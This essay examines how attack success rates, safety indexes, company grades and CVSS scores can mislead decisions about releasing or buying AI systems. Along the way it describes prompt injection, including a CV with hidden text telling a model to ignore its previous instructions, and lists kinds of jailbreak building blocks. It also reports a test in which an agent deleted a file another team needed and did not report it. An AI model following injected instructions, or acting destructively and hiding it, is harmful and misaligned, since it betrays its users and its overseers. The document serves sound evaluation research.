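# How aggregate security and safety scores can mislead decisions about AI deployment

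## How test results become a score and a score becomes a release decision

An aggregate score is one number or grade that combines the results of many tests. Companies and governments use such scores to help decide whether to release, buy or approve an AI system. The most prominent one in security testing is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted attacks that a judge counts as successful. Red teamers, who test a system by playing the attacker, used to mainly describe the weaknesses they found. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that red teamers now increasingly report rates, and that readers take those rates as evidence that one system is safer than another.

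The draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides evaluation into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks (standard sets of test items), running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of the reports. These readers will rarely have watched the tests, and the score they receive depends on many choices already made.

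### One agent, from test to decision

Suppose an insurance company wants an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and take actions, to handle small claims. The agent reads customers' emails and attachments, checks prices on repair shops' web pages, drafts replies and pays claims of up to €500. The insurer's security team has to recommend whether to release it.

The team worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system acts against its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. David C attributes the weakness to the way language models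 receive instructions and the material they read as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. A claimant could hide instructions in a repair invoice in the same way.

The team starts by choosing attack classes, which are groups of attacks that work in the same general way or enter by the same route. It picks three routes: the body of an email, an attached document and a web page. It leaves out text inside photographs of damaged cars, because nobody has time to make the pictures, and notes from earlier calls in the claims database, because nobody thinks of them. These omissions reduce the test's coverage, meaning how much of the relevant range of attacks, harms and conditions of use it examines, but readers can't see that from the final score.

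Such gaps are common, and testers often leave them unstated. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34% spell out which risks they leave out. Existing benchmarks can also go unused. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024), a Stanford project, looked for results from developers or benchmark creators for 24 language models on five safety benchmarks. It found full evaluations for 17 of the 120 pairings.

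A scenario is one test situation, which testers may run several times. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, each scenario gives an agent a legitimate task and plants an attack in the data it meets while doing that task. The insurer's team copies that design and writes 20 scenarios for each route, 60 in all. Some of the hidden texts ask the agent to redirect a payment or forward a customer's file. Somewhat more ask it to put a silly sentence in a reply, because those are quick to write. Someone who sees only the score will not know how many scenarios tested each kind of request.

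These 60 attacks are a fixed test set, which means the team wrote them before the test and does not change them in response to the agent's defences. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises after seeing how the system behaves. Success rates can differ greatly between the two. NIST's staff tested an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that is now long out of date, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. They then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for that particular model, developing them on some of the user tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The agent was the same in both tests, so the increase came from the attackers' additional effort.

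Language models can respond differently to the same request, so the insurer's team runs each scenario five times, for a total of 300 runs. The budget allows only five runs per scenario, but a fraudster who can send emails for free can keep trying. When NIST tried five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. If every attack had the same independent 57% chance of success on each try, each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The average reached only 80% because the attacks differed so much in their chances of success, and some still failed after many tries.

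A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, then decides whether the attack in each run succeeded. The insurer uses a second language model, instructed to count an attack only if the agent completed the harmful action, and it marks 12 runs as successes. In nine more runs, the agent tried to make the forbidden payment but the bank's software happened to reject it. A judge instructed to count attempts too would have marked 21 successes.

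*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge can affect results. It used Garak, an open-source program that sends ready-made attacks to language models, and compared two sets of verdicts on the same replies. One set came from Garak's own judges, which mostly look for keywords and patterns, and the other from a language model with a general marking guide. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The disagreement alone does not show which judge was right, but it does mean that a rate from such a scanner depends on the judge as well as the model.

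Now the team combines the marks. If the judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the team made N runs with attacks xᵢ and responses yᵢ, then

ASR = (1/N) × Σ J(xᵢ, yᵢ)

which here is 12/300, or 4%. The formula gives every run equal weight, whether the agent redirected a payment or wrote a silly sentence. It also drops the pattern of the failures. All 12 successes came through attached documents, and they fell in six of the 60 scenarios.

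The last step is to compare the result with a release threshold, the score or finding at which a system may or may not go live. The insurer's threshold is 5%. Other defensible ways to count the same 300 runs would have led elsewhere:

| What the team counts | Result | Below 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a completed harmful action | 12 of 300 = 4% | Yes |
| Runs with a completed or attempted harmful action | 21 of 300 = 7% | No |
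| Scenarios with at least one success in five runs | 6 of 60 = 10% | No |
| Successful runs in the worst attack class | 12 of 100 = 12% | No |

The team reports that 4% of test attacks succeeded, which is below the 5% limit, so the agent passes. The manager who signs the release does not learn that the limit came from an earlier project for a chatbot that, unlike this agent, could not make payments. She also cannot work out from the 4% rate how many successful attacks to expect, because that depends on how many people try. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often the relevant situations arise in real use, and found that systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk.

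### Four things that people call a score

The insurer's 4% is the failure rate of one system. Developers track such rates from version to version and use them in release decisions, buyers compare them across products, and an auditor can check them against a limit that a company has set for itself. The unit varies between tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its tests, lists a 5.7% chance of breaking the chemical-weapons safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon within one attempt. On another test, the model cheated on ordinary tasks in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, measures how much money an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably.

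A severity score rates a single flaw. Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, to help decide which software vulnerabilities to repair first, but *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, cautions that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". A severity score for the insurer's agent would rate the damage a poisoned invoice could do, not how often the attack works.

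An index that covers several hazards combines the results of different tests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) presents an index built from five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis offers it to users and decision-makers who are choosing a model. The index does not yet test for malicious tool calls, which are planned for a future version, so an insurer could not use it to learn whether its AI agent will pay the wrong person.

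Whole companies also receive grades. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine AI companies on evidence that included test results, whistleblower protection and military work. No company scored above C+. A regulator might use such a grade to decide which firms to examine more closely, and a buyer might consult it before signing a long contract. But the grades do not certify how safely any one model performs in production, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

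These scores also feed into each other. The company grades are based partly on results from HELM Safety, a collection of five benchmarks. One of them, HarmBench, consists of 321 unsafe prompts and uses a language model to judge the replies. The model's judgment of a single reply can therefore affect a company's letter grade, after several averages and a human reviewer's discretion. Anyone who wants to know what went wrong has to trace the grade back through these steps.

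### Three questions about one score

The 4% figure describes the insurer's test correctly if the team counted properly and the judge followed its instructions. It is harder to tell whether the figure predicts what the agent will do in use, and harder still to tell whether it is enough to base a decision on. An accurate record of a badly chosen test would neither predict the agent's behavior in use nor be enough for a decision.

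Chouldechova and colleagues make similar distinctions with a medical example. In an imaginary trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Reporting those rates is description. Expecting a similar difference among future patients is inference, and calling the new treatment superior is evaluation, which may also have to consider side effects and cost. For the inference, researchers need to state their estimand, the real quantity that a measured rate is meant to estimate. The insurer never stated one, so its 4% could be an estimate of how often these 60 attacks work, how often similar attacks work, or how often a determined fraudster succeeds.

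NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates the first two of those readings. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the fixed items in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is its expected performance on the wider population of similar items. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed items even when there is too little evidence that they differ on the wider population. Better statistics would help the insurer with unseen invoices that resemble the tested ones, but not with the photographs, which were never in the sample.

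A determined fraudster, by contrast, looks for whatever works. NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks that evaluations capture one moment and may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against each model. The number of successful attacks still differed sharply between models, so the counts could help somebody choose among them.

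Choosing among models is easier than deciding whether any of them is good enough. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the consortium MLCommons, explains that a good grade indicates risk no higher than that of a set of reference models, within the tested scope. Those reference models might all be unfit to pay insurance claims. Even if the insurer's 4% held up in daily use, the decision would still depend on what a wrong payment costs, whether staff can get the money back, and how well human clerks handle forged invoices, which the team has not tested. David C expects some risk of prompt injection to remain whatever the defence, and advises that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model.

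Technical guidance on testing may not cover how to interpret the results. For example, the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network concerned with AI evaluation, leaves interpretation out of its scope.

Defenders of single scores argue that people who must choose between systems need a common measure, even a rough one. Critics of CVSS would replace the score with rules that use a few facts about a flaw and its setting to choose an action directly. Researchers who have seen schools teach to the test distrust any score tied to a reward, because people can learn to raise the score without improving what it was supposed to measure. Others want named people to set out in writing their reasons for a release and the evidence, including test scores.

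## The case for a single score, and what averaging hides

Anyone who wants to compare AI systems now has more test results than they can read. Gray Swan alone runs 17 benchmarks and has published reports on 78 models, and its report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lists 16 separate results. A buyer who consulted a few such sources about four candidates could easily face a hundred numbers in different units. Most buyers won't work through them, and will instead ask a colleague, trust the best-known name or stay with their current supplier. Defenders of single scores argue that a rough score only has to work better than those habits, since these buyers wouldn't have done a thorough assessment anyway.

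Economists have had the same argument about indexes that rank countries on things like competitiveness or sustainability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quotes a description of two camps. "Aggregators" believe that a summary number can capture something real, and that a bottom line attracts attention from the media and therefore from policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would publish a good set of separate indicators and stop there, because they consider the weights in any total arbitrary. The handbook doesn't try to settle the dispute, but it advises treating a composite score as the start of a discussion.

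A shared score also takes the choice of test away from the company selling the product. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers of leading models had used only 12 by March 2024. A company can therefore report the benchmarks on which its model does well. This needn't be dishonest, since engineers naturally test for the problems they have been working on. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI complains that companies usually compare a model with its own predecessor, which shows whether the model improved but not whether it is secure or how it compares with a competitor's.

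FAR.AI also hopes that a public ranking will make companies compete on security, and suggests that governments could require a minimum result when they buy AI systems. So far this is mostly a hope, because the leaderboard dates from July 2026 and the model versions in its first edition came out before any company could have reacted to it.

The boldest claim for scores is that they can beat expert judgement even when their weights are crude. A score applies the same criteria to every system, and an impressive sales demonstration doesn't change it. If it turns out to be wrong, people can trace the error to a particular number, which is hard to do with an impression. All this is plausible as long as higher scores roughly correspond to better systems. But a bad score leads every buyer who uses it to the same wrong system, whereas buyers who relied on their impressions would at least make different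 mistakes.

### How the current scores are built

The newest score is the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis first drew up a list of risks with Nvidia, Microsoft and other firms, covering five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, harmful content, human-AI interaction and bias. The index so far tests parts of two: offensive hacking, and content about self-harm, child safety or mass-casualty weapons. The company started with these harms because almost everybody condemns them. It left out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where much depends on context.

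Five evaluations supply the requests. One is a version of FORTRESS, in which Scale Labs pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one. Another, which Artificial Analysis wrote itself, checks whether a model still refuses when the user tries common tricks. Artificial Analysis then computes the share of harmful requests that the model refused and the share of harmless requests that it answered. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first. The company combines the two rates in a mean that gives refusals more weight.

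Any such average can give quite different models the same score. Suppose a score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with refusals counted double. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 45% of harmless ones would score about 78. So would a model that refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones, but it would let through six times as many harmful requests as the first. A hospital and a company that sells a writing assistant might reasonably prefer different models, and the score would not help either of them choose.

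The test conditions matter too. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without separate safety filters. This setup reasonably represents someone determined to misuse a model, who would not install a filter. But a buyer who adds filters to an open-weight model would be deploying a different system from the one in the ranking.

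FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard covers less in more depth. It reports the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for attacks, largely from papers, code repositories and online forums. A block might be a fictional framing, an encoding, or a forged record in which the model has already complied. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations. A program drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

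Running every combination on every harmful request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in stages:

1. Each combination faced eight requests in each of five domains: biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, explosives, and radiological and nuclear weapons.
2. If it worked on at least four of the eight in a domain, it faced 24 new requests there.
3. If it worked on at least half of those, it faced the domain's full set of 72.

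FAR.AI counts a combination as a universal jailbreak for a given model and domain if it worked on at least 75% of the full set. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 met this threshold against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. From these frequencies, FAR.AI calculates that finding one universal jailbreak by random search costs an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. None met the threshold against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so for those models FAR.AI gives only a lower bound of roughly $14,000.

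The headline figure counts each jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five domains, rather than averaging across them, so a model cannot make up for weak cyber safeguards with strong biological ones. The red-teamer's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they included at least as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3. With results like these, a company could truthfully announce that it had fixed its biological safeguards even though random search was finding more universal jailbreaks overall.

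Because of the 75% mark, an attack that works on 70% of chemical weapons requests adds nothing to the count, just like one that never works. Yet the 70% attack would be very useful to somebody with only one request. FAR.AI itself describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Its dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and the test excludes adaptive attacks.

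Still, the ranking of the models seems robust. Timm and colleagues tried other ways to estimate the cost, which changed the dollar amounts but not the ranking. The red-teamer's combinations and the random ones also succeeded most in mostly the same pairings of model and domain. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Someone who only wanted to know which of the four models to avoid could have found out with a fairly crude search.

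Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, comes closer to what opponents of a single score want. Gray Swan sorts the tracker's 17 benchmarks into nine risk areas, publishes the results separately, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. On the biological weapons test, a single attempt broke the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time.

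Even so, each published result is already an average. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of reward hacking, or cheating on ordinary tasks, that spreads 25 scenarios over 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The results ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The mean over the 25 scenarios doesn't distinguish that kind of cheating from a harmless shortcut.

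Readers given separate results may still average them, and may do it badly. Gray Swan has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but eight for Gemini 4 Neon, so a buyer who averaged everything on each model's page would be comparing scores from different sets of tests. The units differ as well. The OECD handbook advises putting indicators on a common scale first, to "avoid adding up apples and oranges", and lists several ways to do it. These methods can also mislead. One common method sets the best result in the table to 0 and the worst to 1. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the worst model, Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% rate of cheating becomes about 0.12. If the worst model had cheated in 18.6% of runs, as Gemini 4 Hydrogen did, the same 8.0% would become about 0.40, and Neon would look much worse with no change in its behavior.

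AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, grades chat models against reference models. It sends each chat model prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and bad financial advice, and an evaluator model judges the replies. MLCommons acknowledges that the benchmark uses artificial single prompts, so it doesn't show what happens in a long conversation or with a real person in distress. MLCommons also warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, the evaluator's mistakes and variation in a system's answers to the same prompt. A letter or a word like "Poor" doesn't show that uncertainty, and two systems on either side of a grade boundary may hardly differ.

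Stanford's HELM Safety, from 2024, is now mainly of historical interest, but it illustrates how hard it is to find neutral weights. One of its five benchmarks had 58,492 questions about social bias, while another had 100 plainly unsafe prompts. If an analyst pooled all the listed items, the bias questions would make up about 60% of the total. If each benchmark counted equally, each unsafe prompt would weigh as much as 585 bias questions. Weighting the benchmarks equally would also not weight the risks equally, because violence is among the risks listed for four of the five benchmarks and deception for only two.

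HELM Safety has since grown to 81 models, and two of its components, *HarmBench* and *XSTest*, no longer separate the best ones. Stanford AIMS Lab lists both as saturated. HarmBench originally tested each harmful request with 16 attack methods, whereas HELM sends the request alone. A reader who knew HarmBench as a jailbreak test could easily mistake a good HELM result for evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

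The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on the US school scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. Anthropic led in five of the six domains, but the reviewers also criticised it for "questionable military engagements" (Krishan, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026). A reader who sees only the overall grade would miss that criticism.

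### Two systems and five attack classes

An invented example shows what averaging does. Testers try five attack classes on two systems, with 50 scenarios in each class. System A fails in 1 of 50 scenarios (2%) in each of the first four classes and in 16 of 50 (32%) in the fifth. System B fails in 5 of 50 (10%) in every class.

A fails 20 of the 250 scenarios (8%) and B fails 25 (10%), so A has the better overall score. But the fifth kind of attack succeeds against A about three times as often as against B. A's good results on the other four kinds offset its bad result on this one. The OECD handbook calls this compensation and warns that a composite score can hide serious failings in some dimensions.

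In any index that adds up equally weighted results, a perfect score in one dimension can make up for a poor score in another. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, a page from a group that evaluates language models, describes an overall grade of this kind, in which each dimension gets a score from 0 to 100 and counts equally.

Whether A or B comes out ahead depends on how the testers combine the same 250 results:

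| How the testers combine the results | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate, all classes equal | 8% | 10% | A |
| Mean failure rate, fifth class has 40% of the weight | 14% | 10% | B |
| Mean failure rate, fifth class left out | 2% | 10% | A |
| Geometric mean of pass rates | 91.1% | 90.0% | A |
| Number of classes with the lower failure rate | 4 | 1 | A |
| Failure rate in the worst class | 32% | 10% | B |

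Start with the weights. If the fifth class has a share w of the total weight and the other four split the rest evenly, A's score is

2% × (1 − w) + 32% × w = 2% + 30% × w

while B's stays at 10% whatever the weights. The two are level when w is 8/30, or about 27%. With equal weights each class has 20%, so the ranking flips once the fifth class counts about one and a half times as much as each of the others. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much about the importance of an attack.

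They might not even notice that they had disagreed. Suppose the fifth class is malicious documents, and one tester splits it into PDFs and spreadsheets, with 50 scenarios each. If A fails 32% of the time on both, its mean over six classes rises to 12% and B wins, even though the systems are the same and each class still counts equally. The handbook describes equal weighting as a choice like any other, and calls weights "essentially value judgements". It also warns about counting the same thing twice when indicators overlap, but there may still be good reason to keep overlapping classes separate. PDFs and spreadsheets, for example, might need different defences.

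Leaving a class out, as the insurer did with photographs, gives it a weight of zero. If the testers here skip the fifth class, A's failure rate falls from 8% to 2% while B's stays the same, so A looks five times as safe as B. Omissions help uneven systems most, provided the missing class is one where they are weak, and a developer who knows its product will often know which class that is.

One proposed remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes a root. For A's pass rates, that is

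(0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.68)^(1/5) ≈ 0.911

against 0.900 for B. The handbook recommends geometric means to index builders who want less compensation, since a low value drags the result down further than it would in an ordinary average. But a 68% pass rate isn't low enough to change the order here. A's failure rate in the fifth class would have to reach about 36% before the geometric mean favoured B. With the ordinary mean, it would have to pass 42%. The geometric mean does change what a developer gains from repairs. A one-point improvement in A's weak class raises it about 1.4 times as much as a one-point improvement in a strong class, while the ordinary mean rewards both equally.

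An analyst also has to take the geometric mean of the pass rates, not the failure rates. The geometric mean of the failure rates is 3.5% for A and 10% for B, which makes the uneven system look even better. A system with no failures in one class would have a geometric mean failure rate of zero, however badly it did in the others.

For goals that should not offset each other at all, such as economic growth and environmental protection, the handbook suggests a "non-compensatory" method. Its basic form compares systems class by class and records only which does better, not by how much. This stops a very good result from offsetting several poor ones, but it also ignores how bad a very bad result is. The method picks A because A does better in four of the five classes, and it would still pick A if A failed every scenario in the fifth.

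Of the rules in the table that treat all five classes alike, only the maximum, which is the failure rate in the worst class, ranks B higher. But the maximum has drawbacks. Chance alone will make some class look bad. If a system's true failure rate were 10% in every class, and each of the five classes had 50 scenarios, the highest measured rate would average around 15%. A developer who tests more thoroughly by adding a class can get a worse score but never a better one. The maximum also ignores improvement in every class but the worst.

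Mazziotta and Pareto (2020) suggest a way to avoid choosing one rule. In work on well-being in Italian regions, they compute an interval for each region, based on how far good indicators may compensate for bad ones. In the example, A's interval would run from 8% with full compensation to 32% with none, while B's would be 10% at both ends. A buyer who saw both intervals would at least know to ask about A's 32%.

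### Who chooses the attack

The rules look less arbitrary when each is matched to a kind of attacker. An attacker who picks one of the five classes at random and tries once will succeed 8% of the time against A and 10% against B, which are the ordinary means. An attacker who tries one attack from every class will get through at least once about 37% of the time against A and 41% against B, if the attempts are independent. The geometric mean of the pass rates ranks the systems the same way, because both calculations use the product of the pass rates. An attacker who knows about A's weakness will go straight to the fifth class and succeed 32% of the time, a rate that only the maximum captures.

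Real attackers are often closer to the last kind. They can share what works, and the building blocks that FAR.AI used were mostly public already. Trying again is usually easy too, so a blind attacker may not stay blind for long. Attackers also differ greatly in skill. In figures covering 26 models that Gray Swan published with its November 2026 red-teaming contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model's safeguards in 2.8% of them, but only 1,179 people had any success. The 2.8% includes attempts by everyone who never succeeded, while a company that expects skilled attackers should care mainly about the people who did.

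Attackers can also choose between systems. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so the security of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest capable model that attackers can access. An industry average would be of little use here, because even if three out of four models were impossible to break, a would-be bomb maker could still use the fourth.

The argument for reporting the single worst number depends on the attacker being able to swap one class for another and still get what they want. A fraudster who wants the insurer's money doesn't care whether the agent obeys an email or a PDF, so testers should look at the worst of those routes. Harms are different, because a person who wants help with a cyberattack gains nothing from a model's weakness on chemical weapons. For Grok 4.5, FAR.AI put the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks alone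 at about $24, less than half the overall figure, and a buyer worried about hacking should use the cyber figure. When several harms matter, somebody has to judge how bad each one is, because taking the maximum would rank frequent silly sentences in customer emails above occasional stolen payments.

An average is often the right measure when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose the five classes are kinds of insurance claim instead of kinds of attack. Customers file claims for whatever has happened to them, not for whatever the system handles worst. If the fifth kind makes up 5% of all claims, A gets about 3.5% of claims wrong and B gets 10% wrong. Over 10,000 claims, that is about 350 mistakes for A and 1,000 for B, so the insurer should choose A if each mistake costs about the same.

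The weights in this calculation come from the insurer's own records, so they are much less open to dispute. They are unequal, though, and will differ from one business to the next. Gray Swan's reward-hacking rate is a measure of this type, since the agents cheat on ordinary tasks without any attacker. A company that uses agents mostly for one kind of work would do better to look at the scenarios closest to that work than at the mean of all 25.

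An average can be correct for the insurer and still hide a high error rate for some of its customers. If the fifth kind of claim comes mostly from people who write in a second language, those customers would be better off with B, because A will mishandle about a third of their claims while its overall error rate stays under 4%.

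## The case for decision rules instead of scores: the dispute over CVSS

People in software security have rated flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for about twenty years, and they still argue about whether it helps. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, trace CVSS to a working group that a US government advisory council commissioned in 2003. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, took it over in 2005. Some of its best-known critics want rules that end in an action instead of a better score. The action might be to fix a flaw tonight or to leave it until the next regular update.

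Security teams need some way to choose which flaws to fix first. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* counts 29,065 newly published flaws in 2023, up from 18,325 in 2020, and cites research in which the median organisation could fix about 15% of its open flaws in a month. A public score from 0 to 10 is an obvious way to rank them, and rule-makers soon began using it too. According to FIRST's user guide, the payment card industry adopted CVSS in September 2007, and merchants who process cards may not have a flaw that scores 4.0 or more. In 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high ones.

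### From eight answers to one number

FIRST released version 4.0 in 2023, but most of the dispute concerns version 3, so its formula is worth seeing in full. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Four of them concern how easy the attack is. Three concern the damage: to confidentiality (secrets leak), to integrity (the attacker can change data) and to availability (the system stops working). The last, called scope, concerns whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw. Seven of the answers stand for numbers:

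| Question | Possible answers and their numbers |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV): from where can the attacker strike? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical access 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

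If the damage stays within the same scope, the base score follows from four lines:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal

ISS stands for impact sub-score. If it is zero, so is the base score. If the scope changes, a different impact formula applies, with a term raised to the 15th power.

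Take a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit at will, without an account or a user's help, and that causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability:

ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 ≈ 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Base score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

FIRST rates scores of 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical, so this flaw is critical. Its eight answers are also the most common combination. Mell and colleagues counted 73,446 flaws with version 3.1 scores in the US National Vulnerability Database in January 2021, and 9,979 of them, nearly 14%, had these answers. A team that can fix only 15% of its flaws could spend almost all its time on flaws with identical scores.

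Now take Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys, but not change anything or stop the server. The exploitability is the same as before, and only confidentiality counts as damage:

ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

Base score = 3.60 + 3.89 ≈ 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5

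Under version 2, Heartbleed had scored only 5.0. NIST (2014) explained that analysts using version 2 typically counted a weakness in a single application as a "partial" loss to the whole system, even when that application was very important. Moore, who co-wrote a 2015 article for IBM, looked at 21 examples and found that two-thirds of the scores rose with version 3. Some fell, including the score for POODLE, another flaw in web encryption, which dropped from 4.3 to 3.1. This moved POODLE from above the card industry's limit to below it, although the flaw itself had not changed.

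### Arithmetic on grades

The grades none, low and high form an ordinal scale, which ranks them without measuring the distance between them. But CVSS assigns 0.56 to a high loss and 0.22 to a low one, which implies that a high loss is about two and a half times as bad. The formula then combines these numbers with numbers for quite different things, such as whether a user has to click on a link. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021), in *Time to Change the CVSS?*, objected that FIRST had justified neither the numbers nor the equation, and mocked the result as "faster + fastest = 6". They had made much the same case in a 2018 white paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*. Aitel (2019) recommended that paper in a mailing-list post, *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, and added that nobody had good reason to think higher scores meant higher risk.

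The numbers FIRST assigns to "none", "low" and "high" can decide which of two flaws ranks first. If two flaws are equally easy to exploit over the internet, one that causes only a high loss of confidentiality scores 7.5, and one that causes a low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 7.3. If FIRST had set "low" at 0.25 instead of 0.22, the second would score 7.6 and rank first. Both values keep "low" between "none" and "high", so a team that knew only the order of the levels couldn't say which flaw was worse.

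FIRST had a practical reason for its numbers. Its CVSS group graded a set of real flaws by hand, and consultants from Deloitte adjusted the formula until the scores roughly matched the grades. FIRST accepted scores up to 0.5 outside the intended band, explaining that correcting one mismatch caused others, some potentially worse. The formula therefore summarises expert opinion and doesn't derive from any theory of harm, which is a reasonable way to build a score if the summary is accurate.

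Mell and colleagues tested how closely the official CVSS scores match expert judgment. They asked 12 members of the CVSS group to compare 66 types of flaw, which made up 90% of the flaws in the database, and judge which of each pair was more severe. They merged the 12 orderings into one with a voting procedure, then looked for the scores closest to the official ones that fit this order. The two sets of scores differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, and 65 of the 66 types stayed in the same severity band.

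This is decent evidence that the formula ranks common flaws roughly as its maintainers would, but not that the maintainers are right about which flaws do the most harm. The experts also didn't assign any scores or bands themselves. The comparison scores started from the official ones and moved only as far as the agreed order required, which makes a close match easier to get. The agreed order also hid considerable disagreement. Two experts typically disagreed about 22.5% of the pairs, and in 14.4% they put the two flaws in opposite orders. One expert repeated the whole exercise and contradicted the first attempt on 27.9% of the pairs. The other 2,430 combinations of answers that produce a score above zero remain untested.

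Jonathan Spring, the lead author of the 2018 and 2021 critiques, was second author of this study and one of its 12 experts. The study concedes that arithmetic on grades is usually invalid, but argues that it does no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws, just as an engineer can rely on a tested machine without knowing why it works. This argument applies to a team that starts at the top of the list and works down, but not to a merchant who has to keep scores below 4.0, because a fixed limit uses the number itself.

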